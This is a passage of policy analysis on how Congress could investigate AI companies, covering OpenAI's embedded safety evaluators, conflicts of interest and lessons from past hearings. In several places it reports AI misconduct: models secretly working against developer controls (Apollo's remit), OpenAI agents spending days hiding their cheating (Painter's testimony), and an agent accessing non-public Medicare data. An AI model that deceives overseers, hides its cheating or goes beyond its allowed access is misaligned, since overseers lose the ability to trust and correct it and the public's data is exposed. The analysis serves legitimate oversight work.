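In September, after Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

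| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a wider review of monitoring is still under negotiation |
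| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for bad behaviour; six weeks, with a second study planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors will see much more than an ordinary customer could. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run, though no law required OpenAI to offer either the access or this discretion.

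But OpenAI can still withhold a lot. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that the company can refuse Apollo information for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that in many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect its findings, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

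The rules about employees are the most restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the industry has not yet agreed on standards for this kind of work.

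Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims, but it also lets the company block publication of the engineer's account when Apollo can't establish it from other evidence. A congressional committee that interviews the same engineer doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation.

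Employees may still be cautious about helping an assessor. The AI commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face review, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. The dismissals may have been justified, but colleagues could easily conclude that such help is risky. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he asked colleagues why they were bargaining at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

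OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some limits, since an assessor who sees its training methods could later work for a competitor. CNA reported that AI companies share this worry. In the summer's monitoring review, OpenAI reduced this risk by escorting the researchers and giving them computers that stayed on the premises. It could take the same precautions while letting assessors choose whom to interview. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale think the present limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

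OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, so a committee should treat it as help for OpenAI's engineers and not as an outside check on them. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that the firm values its independence.

As thezvi pointed out, none of the four is assessing whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies or who let the tests continue in June. If OpenAI cites the programme in response to a request for internal messages, a committee chair should reply that the programme covers a different subject. The assessors could still help an inquiry. Apollo's four-month assessment should end around March, and a committee could then ask Apollo what it requested, what OpenAI refused and which questions it could not answer.

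### Campaign money and lobbying

OpenAI's president can pay for advertisements that help or hurt members of a congressional committee, although the company cannot choose who sits on it. Companies may not give money directly to candidates for Congress, but they and their executives can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, according to its filings with the Federal Election Commission. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political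 group that backs candidates in favour of stronger AI safeguards. Meta has funded its own super PACs, mostly for state elections.

These gifts show that people at AI companies are trying to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future announced that it would oppose the House campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Members considering an AI inquiry will have noticed. But a donation does not show that anyone in Congress changed an investigation because of it, and Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI even though the company's president was a major donor to a group supporting the U.S. president, who belongs to Hawley's party.

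Mike Johnson's independence is harder to judge. He met Altman in June and controlled whether the House would hold the hearings Casar requested, so the meeting may look like influence, but plenty of Republicans who had not met Altman also opposed strict rules. A meeting followed by a decision that suits the company is a reason to look for documentation of influence, which would need to be something like an email in which the company's lobbyist asks for a hearing to be dropped and a reply agreeing to it.

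Anthropic's money creates a less obvious problem if a committee chair gets help from a group that Anthropic funds and then investigates only OpenAI, because the investigation would damage Anthropic's main competitor. The chair might have excellent reasons for starting with OpenAI, but they would be easier to believe if both companies received the same core questions. That would probably also produce a better inquiry.

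Lobbying reports are less informative than campaign filings. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic the year before. Meta reported more than $25 million, though it lobbies on many other subjects. The quarterly reports list a company's lobbyists and the issues they raised, but companies don't have to say which members they met or what they asked for. The law also exempts testimony and written replies to a committee's specific questions. A company's lawyers could therefore spend months negotiating over an inquiry, and little of it would appear in the filings.

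A committee chair can keep a log of every contact with the company about the inquiry and publish it with the report. Staff from both parties should attend meetings with the company. Readers could then see whether the committee narrowed a request after a meeting and what reason it gave at the time.

### Staff, fellows and consultants

Congressional staff who investigate an AI company may hope to work for one later, at a much higher salary. In 2024, OpenAI hired a former aide to Senator Lindsey Graham as a lobbyist. Such moves are legal and common, and they do not mean the aide did the company any favours while in Congress. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former representatives one year. Senior staff face narrower lobbying limits for one year. But a former investigator may still advise a company privately on how to answer a subpoena.

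Before the inquiry starts, the committee can set its own rule requiring investigators to tell the chair and ranking member as soon as they discuss a job with a company under investigation, and to stop working on the case. The committee should ask investigators who come from the industry about shares as well as past employment, because an engineer who left OpenAI two years ago may still own enough of it to care how the inquiry ends.

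Fellows raise a similar problem because someone outside Congress usually pays them. In 2023, Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed AI fellows in Senate offices with funding from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also places AI fellows, received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Some of the industry's critics thought Horizon's fellows worried too much about catastrophic risks, and others objected to the companies' funding.

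These funders mostly create an appearance of influence over the fellows' advice. A fellow paid from a pool of donations may not know or care who contributed, and a committee that refused every fellow with such funding might have nobody who could read a transcript. Publishing the funders' names and keeping fellows off cases involving their funders would be enough. A fellow supported partly by OpenAI could still help draft a general bill on AI testing or teach colleagues how agents work.

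The committee should ask consultants for a list of their clients over the past three years and any current bids for work. CrowdStrike, for example, could not credibly advise it on the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hired the firm to validate OpenAI's own findings. Independent advice is harder to find among smaller research groups, because OpenAI's November programme has created working relationships with four of the organisations a committee would be most likely to consult, and few others have the same skills. Unless Congress pays for some experts of its own, its only available advisers may be people who depend on the companies or have never seen their systems.

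### Witnesses who depend on the companies

Chris Painter told senators in September that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. His organisation signed an agreement for further work at OpenAI within seven weeks of that testimony. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has also testified in the Senate about AI models that work against their developers. Both organisations need the companies' cooperation to do the research that makes their testimony valuable.

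This is a conflict of interest, but it does not mean either witness held back. Painter's testimony was among the most damaging OpenAI has faced. It is harder to detect what a dependent witness leaves out. Someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may know about a serious weakness but be unable to mention it in public, and senators who do not know about the agreement may take the witness's silence as reassurance.

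House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose certain federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing, but not money or computing credits from an AI company. Committees should ask witnesses to disclose this support too, along with any agreement that limits what they can say. If there is such an agreement, the committee can subpoena the witness and take the sensitive testimony in private.

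Former employees also have interests. They may own shares, resent their old managers or run an organisation that benefits from public alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified alongside Painter, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose his shares. His refusal is good evidence of sincerity, but senators should still check his claims against documents. Testimony from less independent witnesses needs more checking, though even a completely independent witness can be wrong.

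### The seven questions applied

The table's examples are OpenAI's August report, the METR and Redwood review, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Microsoft. It assumes the committee's chair has the power to subpoena. Conflicts of interest can arise in every column. The board's deputy chair, for example, stepped aside because she worked for one of Microsoft's competitors.

| Question | Company report | Invited review | Expert board | Committee inquiry |
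|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | The company | The company invited the organisations | Federal officials | The majority party chooses the chair, who hires most of the staff |
| Who paid them? | The company | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits | The government; private members also had other jobs | Congress, though outside funders may pay fellows |
| Who set the scope? | The company | The company set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The government and the board | The chair, within the committee's jurisdiction |
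| What could they see? | Everything the company had kept | Whatever the company supplied on request | Whatever companies and agencies volunteered | Whatever the committee can obtain by request or subpoena |
| Who could redact? | The company | The company, with a warning to readers about important cuts | The board | The chair, after hearing the company's objections |
| Who decided on publication? | The company | The reviewers, subject to the company's redactions | The government | The majority, though the minority can publish its own report |
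| What could they lose by criticising the company? | Sales, lawsuits and their own jobs | Access for future research | Business relationships; officials could also lose their seats if they displeased the president | Campaign support and future jobs in the industry |

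## Public hearings, closed interviews and party politics

On 4 December 2026 Elon Musk called congressional hearings "fake" and "just politicians looking for soundbites". He was replying to a SpaceX employee who complained about senators interrupting Jensen Huang of Nvidia the day before, IBTimes UK reported. Musk has an interest in the matter because Senator Blumenthal is pressing SpaceX for documents. But people who want more oversight make a similar complaint. POGO's *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026* (2026) argues that members increasingly seem to design investigations to find "the sound bites that will produce attention".

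Other critics think Congress holds too few hearings. In an April memo, House Oversight Democrats (2026) complained that the committee's Republican majority had replaced many hearings with informal roundtables. The full committee had held no hearing since 4 March, and its subcommittee on federal law enforcement had held none since September 2025.

When a chair stops holding hearings, the minority loses airtime and a chance to propose subpoenas, which members can do at a formal hearing. In July 2025 a Democrat on the same law enforcement subcommittee moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans voted with the Democrats, and the motion passed 8–2.

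Defenders of hearings usually argue that public testimony creates a record anyone can check, and that companies sometimes act to avoid embarrassment, as Boeing did when it named the members of its door team. A closed interview puts less pressure on the company but gives staff hours to follow up on an evasive answer, whereas a member of Congress at a hearing usually has five minutes.

### What researchers have measured

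Political scientists have tested parts of this argument, although mostly on hearings about the government. In the largest study of members' behaviour, *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, Ju Yeon Park scored about a million statements from 12,820 House hearings held between 1997 and 2016. She counted a statement as grandstanding if the member praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass the witness. Online workers compared 3,000 sample paragraphs in pairs and chose the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. Park trained software on their choices and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100. On paragraphs not used in training, the software's scores correlated at 0.70 with scores based on the workers' choices.

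Park compared each member's scores across Congresses. Members scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House, and 1.3 points higher when it did. These effects are modest, since a typical member's score varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another. Members scored about a point lower as committee chairs than as ordinary members, perhaps because chairs have other ways to get what they want.

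These results suggest that Republicans will grandstand somewhat more after they lose the House in January. Park also reports that majority members grandstand more when the other party holds the White House, which will be the Democrats' position. But that estimate, 1.35 points, is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Her method measures only how theatrical statements are relative to one another, not how much of a hearing is theatre.

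Members may have good reason to grandstand. Park's later study, *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), found that each additional point on her scale was associated with a 0.07 percentage point increase in a member's vote share at the next election. The typical rise of 4.3 points would correspond to a gain of about 0.3 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race. Park says the link may not be causal. She also found that the reward was concentrated in hearings where many members spoke, as they would if Altman testified.

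*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or their implementation. A hearing on what went wrong at OpenAI will therefore probably involve more grandstanding than one on how to isolate a test from the internet. A committee chair could hold the two hearings on separate days and call engineers as witnesses at the second.

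None of this shows that theatrical questions are uninformative. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) asked ten current and former congressional staff to compare members' questions from 183 five-minute rounds in House and Senate oversight hearings between 2007 and 2010. For each pair of rounds, the staff chose which presented or requested more facts and which seemed more intended to make the witness uncomfortable.

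The two ratings had an estimated correlation of +0.14, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.27. If confrontation crowded out information, the correlation should have been clearly negative. Members of the president's party were about two-thirds of a standard deviation less confrontational but no less informative. When undergraduates instead of staff rated a similar set of rounds, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.92. People without experience of hearings may see an angry senator and assume that no facts are coming out, which could explain some of the online contempt for hearings.

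The study is a limited guide for company inquiries because Eldes and her colleagues used only hearings with at least one government witness, and they removed the witnesses' answers before anyone rated the questions. It shows that a harsh question can be a request for facts, but not that a chief executive will supply them.

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed*, studied congressional witnesses using records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 appearances from 1960 to 2018. About 25% of the witnesses with a known affiliation were federal officials, 9% came from corporations and 8% from universities and think tanks. Committees relied more on officials and academics, whose testimony tends to be more analytical, when exploring a subject than when considering a bill. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on Congress's own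 experts sharply reduced the number of technical and scientific witnesses they invited, perhaps because staff need some expertise to know which outside experts to call. The data cannot show whether any of these witnesses told the truth or withheld something.

Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler provide the best evidence that congressional investigations affect public opinion. They compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006 with presidents' approval ratings. They estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month reduced a president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points. In a survey experiment, they also found that an accusation did more damage when it came from a congressional committee than when it had no congressional source.

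Companies do not have approval ratings, and investors may not react to hearings as voters do. Facebook's share price rose by about 4.5% on the first day of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony in 2018. Nvidia's shares fell early on the day of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing but had recovered nearly all of the loss by the end of the hearing, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. The shares had already lost more than a quarter of their value in the previous month. Investors may have learned little from either hearing, or may have expected something worse.

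### Facebook in 2018 and CrowdStrike in 2024

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook denied that this was a breach, because it had allowed the quiz's developer to collect the data, though not to pass it on. Zuckerberg testified to two Senate committees on 10 April and a House committee the next day, for about ten hours in total.

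Facebook had already announced that up to 87 million people were affected. At the hearings, Zuckerberg said that his own data had been taken and that it had been a mistake to believe Cambridge Analytica when it said in 2015 that it had deleted the files. Senator Kamala Harris asked whether he had taken part in a decision not to tell users at that time. He said he did not remember such a conversation. Because 44 senators were taking turns, none could spend half an hour finding out who might remember it.

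Facebook disclosed more in June, when it sent the House committee 747 pages of written answers to members' follow-up questions. It listed 52 companies that had received user data to build Facebook features into their products, and said it had given 61 developers extra time to comply with its new limits on data access. In 2019 a lawsuit by the District of Columbia's attorney general revealed internal messages from September 2015 in which Facebook employees had raised concerns about Cambridge Analytica. Zuckerberg had testified that Facebook learned of the problem from a newspaper article in December 2015. Facebook said the employees had been discussing a different issue. Senators could have asked him about the messages if they had obtained them before the hearing.

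The CrowdStrike hearing concerned an outage that involved no unauthorised access. On 19 July 2024 the security firm sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, testified to a House subcommittee on 24 September in place of the chief executive. He apologised, explained how the company now released updates in stages, and told one member that AI had not made the decision to send the faulty one.

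CrowdStrike had published its analysis of the cause seven weeks earlier, so the hearing added few facts about the failure. It was still useful because members could focus on whether the new precautions were adequate. A committee could hold the same kind of hearing with a vendor that has admitted setting up a test wrongly and published the details, but this format would work badly for an incident whose main facts are in dispute.

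### Nvidia's executives, in private and in public

Congress used both formats within three days in its inquiry into whether Nvidia's AI chips were smuggled to China. House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Huang then testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Members told reporters that Teter's account in the House interviews conflicted with Jensen Huang's. Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of the Foreign Affairs Committee, gave an example of what Huang had left out. According to Teter, Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations in China (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). US officials suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence.

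The public learned of this only through the House members, who chose what to tell reporters from two long interviews. Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, said Huang had repeatedly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know". Readers need the interview records to judge whether he was evading questions or members had asked about things a chief executive would not know.

The public hearing was more theatrical, with Senator John Kennedy asking Huang whether he thought Elvis was still alive, but it also produced facts. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that he had spoken to President Trump twice and Vice-President Vance once between his resignation and his reinstatement. He testified that Vance had assured the board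 that reinstating Huang would not threaten national security. Some of Huang's answers repeated his opening statement to the House, but because this hearing was public, anyone could now quote them.

Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member in the outgoing Congress, made good use of the public record. She read out Huang's claim from November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, then asked whether chips had been reaching China when he said it. Huang answered that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he would not say yes or no when she pressed him on whether his earlier statements were true. Warren's questions gave investigators a sworn answer to compare with Nvidia's files, though Park's coders would probably have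 called the questions grandstanding.

The senators learned less about the company's internal decisions. In June 2025, Teter had put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not sell to. Huang said he could not recall when he found out, though an email could establish the date. In his opening statement, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

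### OpenAI before an Australian committee

Nobody spoke for OpenAI at the "Rogue AI" hearing in Washington. Six days later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney. In June, one of OpenAI's agents had got into non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

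Altman also declined to appear at the Australian inquiry. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, his absence reduced the publicity somewhat, but Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI took the matter seriously. Kwon apologised and said the company was reviewing tests of its agents as far back as November 2025 for other breaches.

Kwon also explained the delay. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts when they should have gone to ministers. OpenAI's critics in Congress would have liked a similar explanation of its other delays. He told the committee that the company now monitored models in training in real time, which had let it alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours the week before. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good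 enough'* describes the committee as a group of 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

Kwon's testimony did not cover what happened inside the Australian government after OpenAI's email arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covered this using emails and texts, which showed delays and worries in Canberra.

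| Case | What emerged at the public hearing | What emerged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Zuckerberg's admission that trusting Cambridge Analytica was a mistake | Data-sharing partners, in written answers; employees' early concerns, in a lawsuit |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Details of the new safeguards | The cause of the outage, in the company's own analysis |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Huang's belief that smuggling was happening; his calls with Trump and Vance | The conflict between Huang and Teter, in closed interviews |
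| OpenAI in Australia, 2026 | Why it contacted the wrong people; a further hack in New South Wales | The Medicare breach itself, announced by the prime minister; officials' delays, in emails and texts |

In all four cases, executives used a hearing to apologise, describe improvements and explain mistakes they had already admitted. Evidence about what people inside an organisation had known mostly came from documents or separate interviews. That supports the Levin Center's advice to hold the public hearing after the report. A committee investigating OpenAI should publish its interview records, except for sensitive technical details, with that report so that the public does not have to rely on members' summaries.

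### The Office of Personnel Management breach

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. US officials suspected China. The House Oversight Committee held its first hearing on the breach on 16 June, and the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned on 10 July after members of both parties called for her to go.

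The detailed findings took much longer. In September 2016 the committee's Republican staff published a report of more than 200 pages concluding that the agency could have prevented the theft. The agency's inspector general had warned about weak security for years, and the agency had been slow to require employees to log in with a smart card as well as a password.

Elijah Cummings, the ranking member, rejected the report. In a memo to the committee's Democrats, he argued that the inquiry had revealed inadequate security requirements for government contractors and that the Republicans had failed to deal with this. The intruders had used login details stolen from KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks.

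The two explanations are compatible. The intruders obtained a contractor's password, and the agency's systems accepted it without a smart card. But the Republicans emphasised the failures of officials in a Democratic administration, and the Democrats emphasised private companies. Someone who read only one of the documents might have fixed only one of the two weaknesses. The same could happen with Anthropic and Irregular if one party focuses on the developer and the other on the vendor.

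The report's format made the split easier. House members have a right to add their own views to a report that the committee approves. A chair can avoid including those views by releasing a staff report without a vote, as happened here. Rapallo (2026) counts minority reports among the tools that both parties have used when out of power, but few people will read two reports side by side.

### Working with the minority without giving it a veto

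Both parties were angry with Huang in December. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* described them as "united in attack". This was despite Trump's criticism of the senators questioning Huang, reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). But members can criticise the same target without sharing evidence, and they may stop agreeing once the evidence embarrasses one party. In an AI inquiry, documents about the White House accord could embarrass Republicans, and those about an earlier administration's dealings with the companies could embarrass Democrats.

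Joint letters are useful partly because both parties sign them before they know the answers. A ranking member who has asked for all messages from 27 June will find it awkward to call them irrelevant later. The letter should also tell the company to give majority and minority staff the same documents on the same day. Otherwise the majority can release a damaging email before the minority has seen the reply to it.

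House rules let a committee set aside up to an hour at a hearing for longer questioning of a witness, split equally between the parties, and let staff ask the questions. Each party's half hour would give a lawyer who had read the documents enough time to take Altman through the alarms in order. Members would still get their five minutes afterwards. Some members will dislike giving the best part of a televised hearing to staff, which may be why committees rarely do it.

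The last safeguard is a joint report, but if both parties must agree to every step, either can stop the inquiry. In 2021 House Democrats and some Republicans supported a bill to create an independent commission on the attack on the Capitol. Its members would have been divided equally between the parties, and subpoenas would have needed the agreement of both sides or a majority vote. Senate Republicans blocked the bill. The House then set up a committee with a Democratic majority, and the Republican leader withdrew his nominees after the Speaker rejected two of them. Two Republicans joined the committee against his wishes, and Democrats were able to continue only because they had stopped waiting for his agreement.

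A party can also weaken the findings. If the minority will sign only a report that blames nobody, the agreed text may be useless to anyone writing a law. The Senate Intelligence Committee found a better compromise in its inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election. In 2020 it approved the final volume of its report, almost 1,000 pages long, by 14 votes to 1. Republicans and Democrats then attached separate statements that disagreed about whether the evidence showed collusion by Trump's campaign. Readers could compare those opinions with a factual account that nearly all the members had accepted.

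A chair could apply the same idea from the start by giving the ranking member a week to sign or amend each letter, then sending it even if they cannot agree. The minority would still receive the documents, attend the interviews and have its questions asked, but it could not stop the inquiry by refusing to take part.
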